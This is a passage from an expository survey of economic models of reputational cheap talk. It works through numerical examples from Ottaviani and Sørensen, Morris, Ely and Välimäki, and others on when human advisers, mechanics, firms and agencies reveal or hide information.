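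### How open must the question be?

Even two messages survive only when the listener is very unsure of the state. Let q again be the prior for the high state, and let a be the cutoff above which advisers say "high". An adviser at the cutoff is indifferent if

q/(1 − q) = [(1 − aEt)/(1 + aEt)] × [(2 − Et + aEt)/(2 + Et − aEt)] × [(2 + Et + aEt)/(2 − Et − aEt)].

With Et = 1/2, the right side never exceeds about 1.028. So if q is above about 0.507 or, by symmetry, below about 0.493, no cutoff works and the adviser can only babble.

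To see why the range is so narrow, suppose q = 0.55 and the cutoff is 0. An adviser with a signal of 0 prefers "high", which gives her an expected reputation of 0.488, compared with 0.472 for "low". Raising the cutoff makes "low" safer, because advisers with mildly high signals now say it too. But the adviser at the new cutoff has a higher signal, so she is more confident that the state is high. These effects nearly cancel, so with a cutoff of 0.6, the adviser at the cutoff still expects 0.498 from "high" and 0.485 from "low".

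| Average ability (Et) | How often the signal points in the right direction | Highest prior at which advice is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.507 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.538 |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 0.566 |
| 0.99 | 74.75% | 0.630 |

An adviser with only two possible signals can be honest up to a prior equal to her accuracy, which is 0.625 if she is right 62.5 per cent of the time. Having evidence of varying strength therefore makes it much harder to be believed. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier version of the paper, derives a limit for every reputation. As Et approaches 1, the highest prior at which an adviser can be credible approaches 2/3, and no adviser is credible beyond that.

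When priors are strong, advisers here convey no information because no signal is strong enough to outweigh the prior. In the forecasting example with bell-shaped distributions, however, a sufficiently extreme signal can outweigh any public expectation, and there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser says "above" or "below".

### Can a better-regarded adviser be less useful?

Suppose that q = 0.505, and compare an adviser whose average ability is 0.50 with one whose average ability is 0.49. Each adviser has two informative equilibria, and Ottaviani and Sørensen take the one with the cutoff nearer to 0.

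| Average ability | Cutoff for saying "high" | Probability of the high state after "low" | After "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.357 | 0.42617 | 0.67072 |
| 0.50 | 0.329 | 0.42101 | 0.67058 |

A listener who will invest only if the high state has a probability of at least 0.6707 should consult the adviser with the lower reputation. If she says "high", he invests. The adviser with the higher reputation can never persuade him. Her signals are better, but she says "high" on slightly weaker evidence, which more than offsets that advantage.

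The example proves that a better-regarded adviser need not be more useful for every decision, but it doesn't show that she is usually worse. The less well-regarded adviser is more useful only if the listener's critical probability falls in a range 0.00014 wide. Between 0.42101 and 0.42617, a range about 37 times as wide, only the better-regarded adviser is useful.

In this equilibrium, an adviser with an average ability of 0.50 and a signal just below 0.329 says "low" even though she thinks the high state is about 59 per cent likely. The listener understands that "low" means only that she lacks strong evidence for "high".

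### When the adviser knows her own ability

So far the adviser has known no more about her ability than the listener does. If she has learned from experience how good she is, she may be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose the states are equally likely and the listener expects her to state her true probability for the high state, which is (1 + st)/2. Only an adviser with an ability of at least 0.8 can honestly state a probability of 0.9, so confidence is evidence of ability, and every adviser would like to claim certainty. But Ottaviani and Sørensen find that if the listener expects her to report her signal instead, she still wants to move her report towards what he expects, though less so if she is more able.

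An adviser who knows her ability can also convey something when one state is already thought much more likely. In the earlier example with two signals, the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time if able and 60 per cent if weak. At q = 0.8, she can only babble if she doesn't know her ability. When advisers know their ability, an able one with a low signal thinks the low state is 69 per cent likely and says "low". A weak one with the same signal still thinks the high state is 73 per cent likely. But if weak advisers always said "high", saying "low" would prove ability, so they would want to say it too. In equilibrium, a weak adviser with a low signal says "low" about 55 per cent of the time. The listener's average squared error is 0.132, compared with 0.160 under babbling, and is almost exactly what it would be if both types always reported their signals.

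By the same reasoning, the model with continuous signals has an informative equilibrium at every prior. If only the ablest advisers are willing to contradict a strong consensus, contradicting it earns them a good reputation even when they turn out to be wrong. This result assumes that an adviser cares only about the listener's opinion right after this report. Ottaviani and Sørensen call the assumption strong, because an adviser who knows her ability can also predict how the listener's opinion will change later.

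Advice can be informative without changing a decision. In the two-signal example, the high state has a probability of 0.51 even after "low", so a listener who must bet on the more likely state bets on "high" whatever he hears. Vong (2025), in *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, finds that a listener relies only on his prior information, however well informed the adviser is, exactly when that information is neither noisy enough nor informative enough. Vong's 2026 revision likewise concludes that sufficiently precise prior information helps restore the adviser's influence.

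A small example has a similar pattern. Suppose an adviser knows the state for certain with probability 0.1 and otherwise knows nothing about it, and she knows whether she is informed. If she is, she tells the truth. Otherwise, she guesses in the way that best protects her reputation.

| Prior (q) | Chance that an uninformed adviser says "low" | Probability of the high state after "low" | Listener's bet after "low" |
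|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.45 | low |
| 0.6 | 38% | 0.54 | high |
| 0.8 | 13% | 0.69 | high |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0 | low |

When the prior is very strong, an uninformed adviser won't risk saying "low", so anyone who says it must be informed. A strong prior has the opposite effect in Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model because their adviser never has decisive evidence and doesn't know how good her evidence is. Vong also asks whether advice changes an action rather than how many messages an adviser can use.

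### Several advisers at once

Each of several advisers behaves as she would alone if they report simultaneously, each cares only about her own reputation, and their errors are independent given the state. At q = 1/2 and Et = 1/2, each gives the right direction 62.5 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 advisers is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Consulting more advisers therefore makes up for the coarseness of each report, but it doesn't help when they babble, as at q = 0.55, where none of the 101 conveys anything.

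Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, under certain assumptions, rivalry does not change how much advisers reveal. Suppose there are two advisers with two signals each, the states are equally likely, and each adviser values only the probability that she is able and her rival is not. As before, an honest adviser's reputation becomes 0.6 if she is right and 0.2 if she is wrong, and her rival's averages 0.5 whatever the state. Being right is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to her, and being wrong is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Both values are half what they would be without the rival, so the same message is best.

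The general proof has the same structure. An adviser's message can't change what the listener thinks of anyone else, and the others' reputations stay the same on average. This requires the advisers' abilities to be independent of one another and of the state, and their signals to be independent given the state and their abilities. It also requires each adviser's payoff to be an expected value over everyone's true ability.

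A prize for the adviser with the highest reputation violates the last condition, because her payoff then depends on how the reputations rank. Contests can also reward standing out, as in a model by David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum that Ottaviani and Sørensen mention, where forecasters share a prize for being exactly right. If nine forecasters back an outcome with a probability of 0.8, a tenth who joins them can expect 0.08 of the prize, while one who backs the alternative can expect 0.2. This incentive makes forecasts more varied, but not necessarily more informative. However, the contest between an expert and a quack, described earlier, leads the expert to tell the truth, and Hörner and Onuchic find that the judge in that contest does best if the two speak at the same time.

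### Advisers who speak in turn

When advisers speak publicly one after another, each one's message changes the prior for the next. If q = 1/2 and Et = 1/2, as before, and the first adviser says "high", the probability of the high state rises to 0.625. That is well above 0.507, so the second adviser can't say anything credible. She leaves the probability at 0.625, and the third adviser faces the same problem. They would naturally all repeat the first message. A listener would be right more than 99 per cent of the time after hearing 101 advisers at once, but only 62.5 per cent of the time after hearing them in turn.

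Ottaviani and Sørensen call this *reputational herding*. They prove that, unless the state is exactly 0, only a finite number of advisers will ever be informative, if each informative message carries at least some minimum amount of information. Earlier models of herding concerned people who act in turn for their own benefit and copy their predecessors once those choices outweigh their own evidence. Such models need coarse actions. The economist Ivo Welch observed that if analysts could report everything they knew, the latest report would sum up all the earlier ones, so he assumed that they could say only things like "buy", "hold" and "sell". When advisers care about their reputation, their messages become coarse without this assumption.

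David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein had given a different explanation in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). They assumed that able advisers tend to receive the same signals, even when those signals are wrong, so agreement is a sign of ability. For example, suppose that able advisers all see one signal, which is right 75 per cent of the time, while each weak adviser sees the result of her own coin toss. Half of all advisers are able, and the states are equally likely. The first adviser has said "high", and the listener expects the second to be honest too. The table gives the second adviser's reputation.

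| Second adviser's message | State | Reputation if able advisers see the same signal | Reputation if all signals are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "high" | high | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| "high" | low | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "low" | high | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| "low" | low | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If able advisers see the same signal, two advisers who disagree can't both be able. The second adviser then never earns a better reputation by contradicting the first than by agreeing, even when the first was wrong. So if the first says "high", the second says "high" too, whatever her signal. If signals are independent, a second adviser who sees a low signal after hearing "high" thinks the two states are equally likely. She is indifferent between the two reports, so she can report honestly.

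Scharfstein and Stein attributed herding mainly to this correlation. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that herding can occur without it, as it does among the 101 advisers, whose signals are independent. Scharfstein and Stein also chose a prior at which the first adviser could be informative, and allowed only two possible signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, point out that the loss of detail can't appear in a model with two possible signals, because the most informative equilibrium is either fully honest or empty.

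### When the listener may misunderstand

An adviser may also keep quiet because she fears that the listener will misunderstand her. Guembel and Rossetto (2009), in *Reputational Cheap Talk with Misunderstanding*, model an adviser who receives one of two possible signals about two equally likely states. Before receiving a signal, she learns how likely the listener is to understand her and decides whether to speak. The listener never learns this likelihood. If she stays silent, her reputation doesn't change.

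Suppose the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time if able and 60 per cent if weak, and the chance that the listener understands her is equally likely to be 100, 90, 80 or 70 per cent. If she always spoke, he would assume the average chance of 85 per cent. When the true chance was 70 per cent, he would blame her for too many of the errors, and her expected reputation would be 0.482 instead of the 0.5 she could keep by staying silent. So she stays silent at 70 and 80 per cent. The listener then assumes an average chance of 95 per cent whenever she speaks, so she stays silent at 90 per cent too. She therefore speaks only when he is certain to understand her.

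The adviser stays silent because the risk of being misunderstood varies, not because it is large. If the chance of being understood were always 70 per cent, the listener would allow for it correctly and the adviser would be willing to speak.

This unravelling resembles the way "I don't know" drives out other messages in the two-message model, but the results rest on different assumptions. Guembel and Rossetto's adviser can report her signal fully when she speaks, because she can receive only two signals and the states are equally likely. She also decides before seeing her signal whether to speak, so her silence reveals nothing about it. Ottaviani and Sørensen's adviser can receive signals of every strength, can't stay silent, and knows that the listener will hear her correctly.

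Guembel and Rossetto's adviser would speak more often if she earned a fee for speaking, or if she knew her own ability and might look weak by staying silent. She would speak less often if she had to address all her listeners at once, because she would then speak only when every listener understood her as well as they ever could. The listener whose understanding varies most can therefore determine what everyone hears.

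Guembel and Rossetto apply this to Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that stopped companies from giving material information only to selected analysts and investors. In surveys by two industry associations, 57 and 72 per cent of respondents said companies disclosed less substantive information afterwards. That fits the model, but some analysts had lost privileged access under the rule and so had reason to complain.

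## Does caring more about the future make an adviser more credible?

An adviser who cares more about the future has more reason to protect her reputation. In Sobel's model, this makes the enemy tell the truth for longer, but in Morris's model it can make the good adviser lie. A general result in game theory suggests that patience should help, but in one well-known example it leaves everyone worse off.

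These models measure patience with a *discount factor*, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff next period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today, so a very patient player has a δ close to 1. A player's average payoff is the constant payoff per period that she would value as much as the payoffs she actually gets.

### The case for patience

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the general result in 1989. A long-lived player meets a new partner each period, and each partner knows what she did before. Suppose the partners believe there is some chance, however small, that she is a commitment type who always takes a particular action. If she is patient enough, she earns almost as much in every equilibrium as she would if she could bind herself to that action.

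Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the argument with the example of a firm that sells to a new customer each period. The firm chooses how much effort to put in, and the customer chooses between a customised product and a standard one.

| | Customer buys customised | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | firm 2, customer 3 | firm 0, customer 2 |
| Low effort | firm 3, customer 0 | firm 1, customer 1 |

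Low effort always earns the firm 1 more than high effort, so in a single sale it chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and the firm earns 1. If it could commit to high effort, it would earn 2. When customers are certain that the firm is ordinary, repeating the sale may not help, because there is still an equilibrium in which the firm earns 1 from every sale.

Now suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is committed to high effort. A customer buys the standard product only if he thinks high effort is at most 50 per cent likely. If he then sees high effort, the probability that the firm is committed at least doubles, because a committed firm was certain to make high effort. Six doublings take the probability from 1 per cent to 64 per cent, and from then on every customer buys the customised product. So an ordinary firm that always made high effort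 would earn 0 in at most six periods and 2 in all the others.

The firm may not behave like this in equilibrium, but it must earn at least as much as it would by doing so, or it would switch. Even if the six bad periods all come first, its average payoff from behaving this way is 2δ⁶, which is 1.06 if δ = 0.9, 1.88 if δ = 0.99 and 1.99 if δ = 0.999. Patience helps because the number of bad periods depends only on how sceptical customers are at the start, and a more patient firm gives those periods less weight.

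In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to partners who see only noisy evidence of what the player did. Cripps and colleagues found that such reputations eventually disappear. The two findings are compatible because the disappearance can take a very long time.

The argument requires that the firm can surprise its customers, which is possible only if they see what it does even when they distrust it. But people who distrust a professional usually don't hire her, so they don't see how she would act.

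### The honest mechanic

In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) study a mechanic who serves a new motorist each period. The motorist's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. She is the adviser and he is the listener, though she also carries out the repair. If he hires her, he gains u from the right repair and loses w from the wrong one, with w larger than u. If he doesn't hire her, he gets 0. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as her customer, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see whether earlier ones hired her and which repairs she made, but not which repairs the cars needed.

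If u = 1 and w = 2, hiring a bad mechanic is worth −0.5 on average, because she makes the right repair half the time. If good mechanics are honest, hiring a mechanic with reputation λ is worth λ − 0.5(1 − λ), which is positive when λ is above 1/3. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines she sees and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement halves the odds that a mechanic is good. A single tune-up proves that she is good. The table is for a mechanic who starts with a reputation of 0.99.

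| Engines replaced in a row | Reputation if good mechanics are honest | Value of hiring her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

Customers would stop coming after a mechanic replaced eight engines in a row. Only one good mechanic in 256 would start with eight cars that all needed new engines, so the problem seems minor.

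But suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the eighth car needs one too. If she replaces it, she earns 1 today and nothing afterwards, an average of 1 − δ. If she does a useless tune-up instead, she loses 2 today but proves that she is good. If customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good, she then earns 1 in every later period, and her average is −2(1 − δ) + δ. She prefers the tune-up if δ is above (u + w)/(2u + w), which is 3/4 here.

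The eighth customer can work this out, so he expects a tune-up from a good mechanic, whatever his car needs, and a new engine from a bad one. Either repair has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, so he expects to lose 0.5 whichever type she is, and he stays away. Customers therefore stop coming after seven replacements, not eight. Then a good mechanic who has replaced six engines will avoid replacing a seventh, so the seventh customer stays away too. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, repeats this argument back to the first customer and concludes that nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though everyone is 99 per cent sure that she is good.

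A less patient mechanic does much better. Her average payoff is above 0.999 if δ = 0.7, compared with 0 if δ = 0.8. At δ = 0.7, she would rather make the eighth replacement and lose her customers than harm one of them to keep the rest. Customers know this, so they hire her.

This reasoning assumed that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. If they don't, a tune-up might bring her little later business, so she would have less reason to do a useless one. Customers could then sometimes hire her in equilibrium. But a very patient mechanic would do a useless tune-up for even a modest increase in later business, so customers can keep her honest only by seldom hiring mechanics they know to be good. Ely and Välimäki prove that as δ approaches 1, the good mechanic's best possible average payoff approaches 0.

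### Customers who come back

When the eighth customer stays away, he harms everyone after him. If he hired the mechanic, her choice of repair would show whether she was good, and later customers could use that information. But he would bear the expected loss of 0.5 and get none of the benefit, since he needs only one repair.

Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss if they all have long-run objectives. Suppose the same mechanic looks after a taxi company's cars and δ = 0.9 for both sides. A good mechanic can be honest about the first seven cars. If all seven need new engines, she gives the eighth a tune-up whatever it needs. The company knows this and hires her anyway. It expects to lose 0.5 on that car, but there is a 44 per cent chance that the mechanic is good, in which case it gains 1 from every later repair. Its average payoff from that point is −0.5 × 0.1 + 0.44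 × 0.9, or about 0.34. A good mechanic has no reason to do a useless tune-up earlier, because she no longer loses the company's business by honestly replacing an engine.

Only one good mechanic in 128 reaches the eighth car without having proved herself. The useless tune-up still occurs in this equilibrium, but rarely, and the company accepts it in order to learn whether its mechanic is good.

### Which relationships have this problem?

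Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, look for the features that make the mechanic's patience harmful. They find a wider class of games in which a very patient player earns about as little as if nobody ever dealt with her. These games have four main features:

- Customers can stay away, and if they do, they learn nothing about how she would have treated them.
- They come only if she is likely enough to serve them well, but good service sometimes looks like bad service, as a needed engine replacement does.
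- She can make herself look better by serving them worse.
- Customers can do nothing worse to her than stay away. If they could, they might use the harsher punishment to deter her from useless tune-ups.

One of their examples is a teacher whose students see her earlier evaluations before choosing whether to take her class. A good teacher who administers the evaluations honestly usually gets good ones. A bad teacher teaches poorly but manipulates her evaluations so that they are always good. A long run of good evaluations therefore makes students suspect that a teacher is bad, and a good teacher could improve her reputation by teaching badly enough to get a poor one. Students who foresee this don't enrol, and if the good teacher is very patient, her payoff is close to what she would get if no one ever took her class.

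The problem disappears if customers can see exactly how the mechanic behaves. If her diagnosis were public, replacing an engine that needed it would not count against her. But imperfect reports of whether the repair worked are not enough. Suppose later customers hear whether each car ran properly after the repair, and one report in a hundred is wrong. A good mechanic's new engines rarely seem to fail, but half of a bad mechanic's do. A single apparent failure after a new engine therefore cuts a reputation of 0.99 to about 0.50, so a good mechanic again has a reason to avoid replacing engines. Ely and colleagues find that their result holds for any imperfect reports, however accurate, though more accurate reports may require the mechanic to be even more patient.

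A mechanic can also escape this problem by giving customers money along with the repair, if the gift is large enough that they will come whatever repair they expect. Paying them proves that she is good, because the bad mechanic in this model never gives anything away. A small gift doesn't help, because customers would still stay away if they expected a useless tune-up.

### What if some mechanics are always honest?

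So far the only commitment type has been the bad mechanic. The ordinary good mechanic chooses her repairs strategically. Ely and colleagues add a third type, who is committed to making the right repair. Fudenberg and Levine's argument relies on a good commitment type, so the ordinary mechanic might be safe if customers thought she could be this type.

With u = 1 and w = 2, if the probability of the committed honest type is above 1/3, customers hire the mechanic whatever they expect the strategic type to do. There is then an equilibrium in which a strategic good mechanic gives the first car a tune-up, which proves that she isn't bad, and has customers from then on. If the probability of a bad mechanic is above 2/3, nobody hires the mechanic in any equilibrium.

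Between these extremes the outcome depends on how the two probabilities compare. With the same payoffs, the condition that Ely and colleagues give is enough to guarantee the bad outcome for a very patient mechanic if

P(committed honest) ≤ (1/6) × P(bad)^0.72.

| Probability of a bad mechanic | Probability of a committed honest one up to which the bad outcome is certain |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 in 100 |
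| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7.9 in 1,000,000 |

When both types are very rare, the honest one can be several times as likely as the bad one without preventing the unraveling. Each new engine doubles the odds of the bad type relative to the honest one, so by the time the mechanic is close to losing her customers, they have mostly ruled out the honest type. She therefore still has a reason to do a useless tune-up at that point.

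This also explains why the case doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine. In their argument, a firm can build a reputation by surprising sceptical customers, which a mechanic with no customers can't do. Motorists can keep expecting useless tune-ups indefinitely because they never see what she would have done.

### Morris's adviser over a long career

Unlike the motorists, Morris's listener consults the same adviser repeatedly and can't refuse to hear her. An appendix to Morris extends the two-period game to one that never ends. How much the decision matters to the good adviser and to the bad one varies at random from period to period. Morris considers equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the adviser's current reputation and the current stakes, and a better reputation is always worth more to her.

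In any such equilibrium, the advisers babble whenever the current decision matters little enough to the good adviser. The threshold depends on her reputation and on how much the decision matters to the bad adviser. Information on minor questions is therefore still lost in a long relationship, as it is in the two-period game.

A long horizon has two opposing effects on an adviser's honesty. She has more future decisions to influence, so a good reputation is more valuable to her and she has more reason to lie to get one. But telling the truth will earn her that reputation anyway, so lying only gets it sooner, which matters less when her horizon is long.

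To compare these effects, suppose that every decision is equally important. The bad adviser is impatient and always says "1", while the good adviser is extremely patient but has a reputation close to zero. Suppose the good adviser has just received a high signal. If she lies and says "0", she proves that she is good. If she says "1", the listener ignores her and continues to suspect her until her next low signal, when an honest "0" will prove that she is good. On average she will receive one more high signal before then, so the only benefit of lying is that the listener will believe her report of that signal instead of ignoring it.

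With the squared losses used earlier and γ = 3/4, this is not enough to make her lie. She would like his action to be 0.75, but the lie moves it from 0.5 to 0.25, which raises her loss by 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. Being believed later moves it from 0.5 to 0.75, which lowers her loss by 0.0625. The increase is three times the reduction for any γ, so she tells the truth whatever the value of γ.

Morris shows that the answer can change if the listener has different preferences. Suppose an investor buys hardly anything unless he is at least 60 per cent sure that the asset will rise. If an adviser he distrusts says "1", his confidence stays at 50 per cent, and if she says "0", it falls to 25 per cent. He buys hardly anything in either case, so a lie does almost no harm. But once she has proved herself, her next "1" will raise his confidence to 75 per cent, and he will buy. She therefore prefers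 to lie by saying "0", and there is no equilibrium in which good advisers always tell the truth, however patient they are.

So a patient adviser may be honest here, but patience doesn't guarantee it. An honest adviser whose signals vary will sooner or later say something that a biased one would not, and if she is patient, she can wait until then. Whether she stays honest in the meantime depends on how much she would lose by misleading the listener, which may be little if the listener already distrusts her.

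### A reputation for keeping promises

In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) ask when a patient player can profit from a reputation for doing what she says she will do. In their main example, a firm tells a new customer each period what the quality of its product will be, and then chooses the quality. High quality is cheap to produce half the time and expensive otherwise, and only the firm knows which. If the customer buys, the firm earns 1 from high quality when it is cheap, −1 when it is expensive, and 2 from low quality. The customer wants to buy only if the quality is high.

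A firm with a reputation for always producing high quality would earn (1 − 1)/2 = 0 on average. A firm with a reputation for keeping its word could average 1/2 by announcing and producing high quality when that was cheap, earning 1, and announcing low quality the rest of the time, when customers would stay away.

Customers think the firm may be of an honest type, which chooses its announcements strategically but always does what it has announced if it can. Their belief alone doesn't guarantee the firm the payoff of 1/2, because in one equilibrium both types always announce and produce low quality, and nobody buys. Customers would take an announcement of high quality as a sign of an opportunist and stay away. An honest firm never makes that announcement because it would have to pay for the high quality and would sell nothing.

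The firm avoids this problem if it can't always choose freely. During an inspection, for example, it may be unable to sell low quality. An honest firm must then announce high quality, so customers can no longer treat that announcement as proof of dishonesty. If they doubt it and the firm keeps its word, its reputation rises. As in Fudenberg and Levine's argument, this can't happen many times before customers believe the firm. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) calculate that if the firm in this example can produce only high quality 1 per cent of the time and only low quality another 1 per cent, a patient firm earns at least 0.46 on average in every equilibrium.

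When it makes the announcement, the firm must also usually know what it will be able to do. Otherwise it will sometimes break promises that it meant to keep. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers before unexpected foreign losses wiped them out. If this happens often, customers have trouble telling bad luck from dishonesty.

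The guarantee holds if customers know only whether the firm kept its word in earlier periods, or also know a limited amount about what it announced and did, but it can fail if they know the whole history. An opportunistic firm that wants to seem honest must then also make the announcements that customers expect from an honest firm, much as Morris's adviser has to give the advice that listeners expect from an unbiased adviser.

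These promises are about what the speaker will do, whereas advice is usually about the state of the world. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a reputation for reporting the state truthfully would not be enough in their example. Customers could believe everything the firm said about its costs and still expect low quality.

### A reputation for being honest most of the time

An adviser may not want a reputation for complete honesty. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, quote Alan Greenspan, who told a congressional subcommittee that as a central banker he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence". They apply their model to a health agency that warns the public about an infectious disease. The public wants to take precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency always wants the public to take them.

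Suppose the risk is high 30 per cent of the time. If the agency always told the truth, people would take precautions 30 per cent of the time. If it could commit to a rule, it would always warn of a high risk and also give a false warning in 3/7 of low-risk periods. Half of all its warnings would then be true, which is just enough for people to follow them, and they would take precautions 60 per cent of the time.

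An agency could not easily bind itself by contract to lie at a fixed rate, but it might acquire a reputation for doing so. Suppose the public thinks the agency may be a commitment type that gives false warnings in 40 per cent of low-risk periods. The public learns the true risk after each period, so it can compare the agency's record with that rule. By Fudenberg and Levine's result, a patient enough strategic agency gets people to take precautions at least about 58 per cent of the time in every equilibrium.

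Mathevet and colleagues also describe the equilibrium that is best for the agency. When its reputation is very high, the agency always warns, and people still believe it because they think it is probably the committed type. At lower reputations it mixes true and false reports, and in the paper's computations it usually lies more as its reputation improves. As in Benabou and Laroque's model, an opportunist exploits its reputation most when that reputation is best, although here the agency and the public agree about what to do when the risk is high.

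For any given level of patience, the agency should not imitate a committed type whose rate of lying is too close to the ideal of 3/7. People follow warnings only if the overall rate of false ones is at most 3/7. If the committed type already lies almost that often, a strategic agency can lie only slightly more, so its record looks almost the same as the committed type's and truthful reports do little for its reputation.

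Suppose the agency's reputation is 0.5 and people are following its warnings. A truthful report of low risk can raise its reputation to 0.70 if the committed type lies in 20 per cent of low-risk periods, but only to 0.51 if the committed type lies in 42 per cent. In the second case the gain is so small that the agency does no better than if it had no reputation to build, unless its reputation is already extremely high. A more patient agency can imitate a less honest type because it values even small gains in reputation.

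### Credibility without types

All these reputations depend on the listener being unsure of the adviser's motives. If the listener knows them, the adviser has no type to reveal, and only the threat of punishment can keep her honest. As explained earlier, the threat to ignore a liar forever is weak because both sides would rather forgive and start again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* works out what can replace that threat when the listener learns the truth after each decision.

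A punishment survives renegotiation only if the listener is at least as well off carrying it out as forgiving the adviser. No punishment can meet this condition if he already gets perfect advice and uses it entirely for his own benefit, since any change would make him worse off. He must therefore give the adviser something in normal times that he can take away after a lie.

Suppose a minister consults an official who always wants to spend £20 million more than he would choose. If he learned that £100 million was the right amount for a project, he might approve £105 million. The official would then tell the truth because she gets part of what she wants. If she lied, the minister would keep listening but approve less extra spending for a time, which would hurt her without hurting him. This works only if the extra spending he normally allows is more than a token amount.

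The official can also take her share by inflating her figures. She might report £105 million, and the minister might approve it even though he knows the project needs only £100 million. He would be making the same compromise, although he would seem to have been fooled.

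## Which assumptions decide whether advisers pool or reveal?

In all five main models, the listener judges the adviser by what she tells him, and she knows this. The models reach different conclusions because they differ in what makes an adviser bad, whether a good adviser may lie, and what the listener sees afterwards.

| Model | What reputation is about | What the bad type wants | Can the good type choose to lie? | What the listener sees afterwards | Who pools and who reveals |
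|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | Motives | The opposite of what the listener wants | No | The state, which the adviser knew exactly | Enemies copy friends while they have enough to lose, and one lie exposes them |
| Benabou and Laroque | Motives | To mislead investors in either direction | No | The asset's value, but not the adviser's signal | Opportunists mix truth and lies, and investors slowly find them out |
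| Morris | Motives | A higher action, whatever the state | Yes | The state, but not the signal | Bad advisers say "1" too often; if later decisions matter enough, good ones hide high signals and everyone babbles |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen | Ability | To look able, like everyone else | Yes | The state, but not the signal | Advisers with different signals share messages; with only two signals, they are honest if the prior is not too strong |
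| Ely and Välimäki | Motives | To replace every engine | Yes | The repair, but not which one the car needed; nothing if the customer stays away | Good mechanics would do useless tune-ups to look good, so customers stay away and learn nothing |

The adviser's reason for valuing her reputation matters less. Morris points out that his results for the first period hold whether she hopes to be promoted, re-elected, rehired or believed.

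### Two kinds of evidence about an adviser

A listener who hears a message and later sees the state learns about the adviser in two steps. These are easiest to see in terms of the odds that she is good, meaning the probability that she is good divided by the probability that she is bad:

new odds = old odds × [P(m | good) / P(m | bad)] × [P(ω | m, good) / P(ω | m, bad)].

The first ratio compares how often good and bad advisers send the message. The second compares how often the state that occurred follows the message when each type sends it.

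In Morris's worked example, the odds that an adviser is good start at 1, signals are right three times in four, and a bad adviser always says "1". A good adviser says "1" half as often, so hearing "1" halves the odds. If the state turns out to be 1, the odds rise by half, because a good adviser's "1" is right 75 per cent of the time and a bad one's 50 per cent. They end at 3/4, a reputation of 3/7. Being right helps her, but in an informative equilibrium it never fully restores the reputation she lost by saying "1".

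A surprising message also makes an adviser look bad at first when the listener is unsure of her ability. Suppose the high state has a prior of 0.8, and an able adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 60 per cent. If both report their signals, the able one says "low" 26 per cent of the time and the weak one 44 per cent, so hearing "low" multiplies the odds that the adviser is able by 0.59. If the state then turns out to be low, the odds rise by a factor of 2.54, to 1.5 times their starting value.

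An adviser who wants to look able hides a low signal here because "low" would probably turn out to be wrong. She would report "low" if she were sure the state was low. The adviser in Morris's model, by contrast, has a reputational reason to hide a high signal no matter how sure she is.

### What makes the bad adviser bad

The next table changes only the bad adviser in Morris's example. It shows the reputation of an adviser who starts at 0.5, if the listener expects good advisers to be honest. The last two columns give the average reputation a good adviser with a high signal can expect.

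| How bad advisers behave | After a correct "1" | After a wrong "1" | After a correct "0" | After a wrong "0" | Expected if she truthfully says "1" | Expected if she falsely says "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "1" | 0.43 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Always report the opposite of their signal | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Half always say "1" and half always say "0" | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
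| Report honestly, but their signals are coin tosses | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Only the adviser who always says "1" gives a good adviser a reason to lie. Sobel's enemy and Benabou and Laroque's opportunist have no favourite message, so a good adviser can protect her reputation simply by being right, and telling the truth gives her the best chance of that. Morris concludes that the honest advisers in those two models would still be honest in equilibrium if they could lie and cared about their reputations. The assumption that they always tell the truth therefore doesn't explain the difference between those models and his.

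Two groups of advisers with opposite biases also leave neither message suspect, but only if the groups are similar in size. If more than about 64 per cent of biased advisers favour "1", a good adviser with a high signal again expects a better reputation from saying "0".

This result also depends on there being only two possible answers. If the truth could also lie in between, biased advisers on both sides would have little use for a moderate answer, so giving one would suggest that an adviser was unbiased. Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle, as in economist Douglas Bernheim's model of conformity. The listener would then lose information about extreme states.

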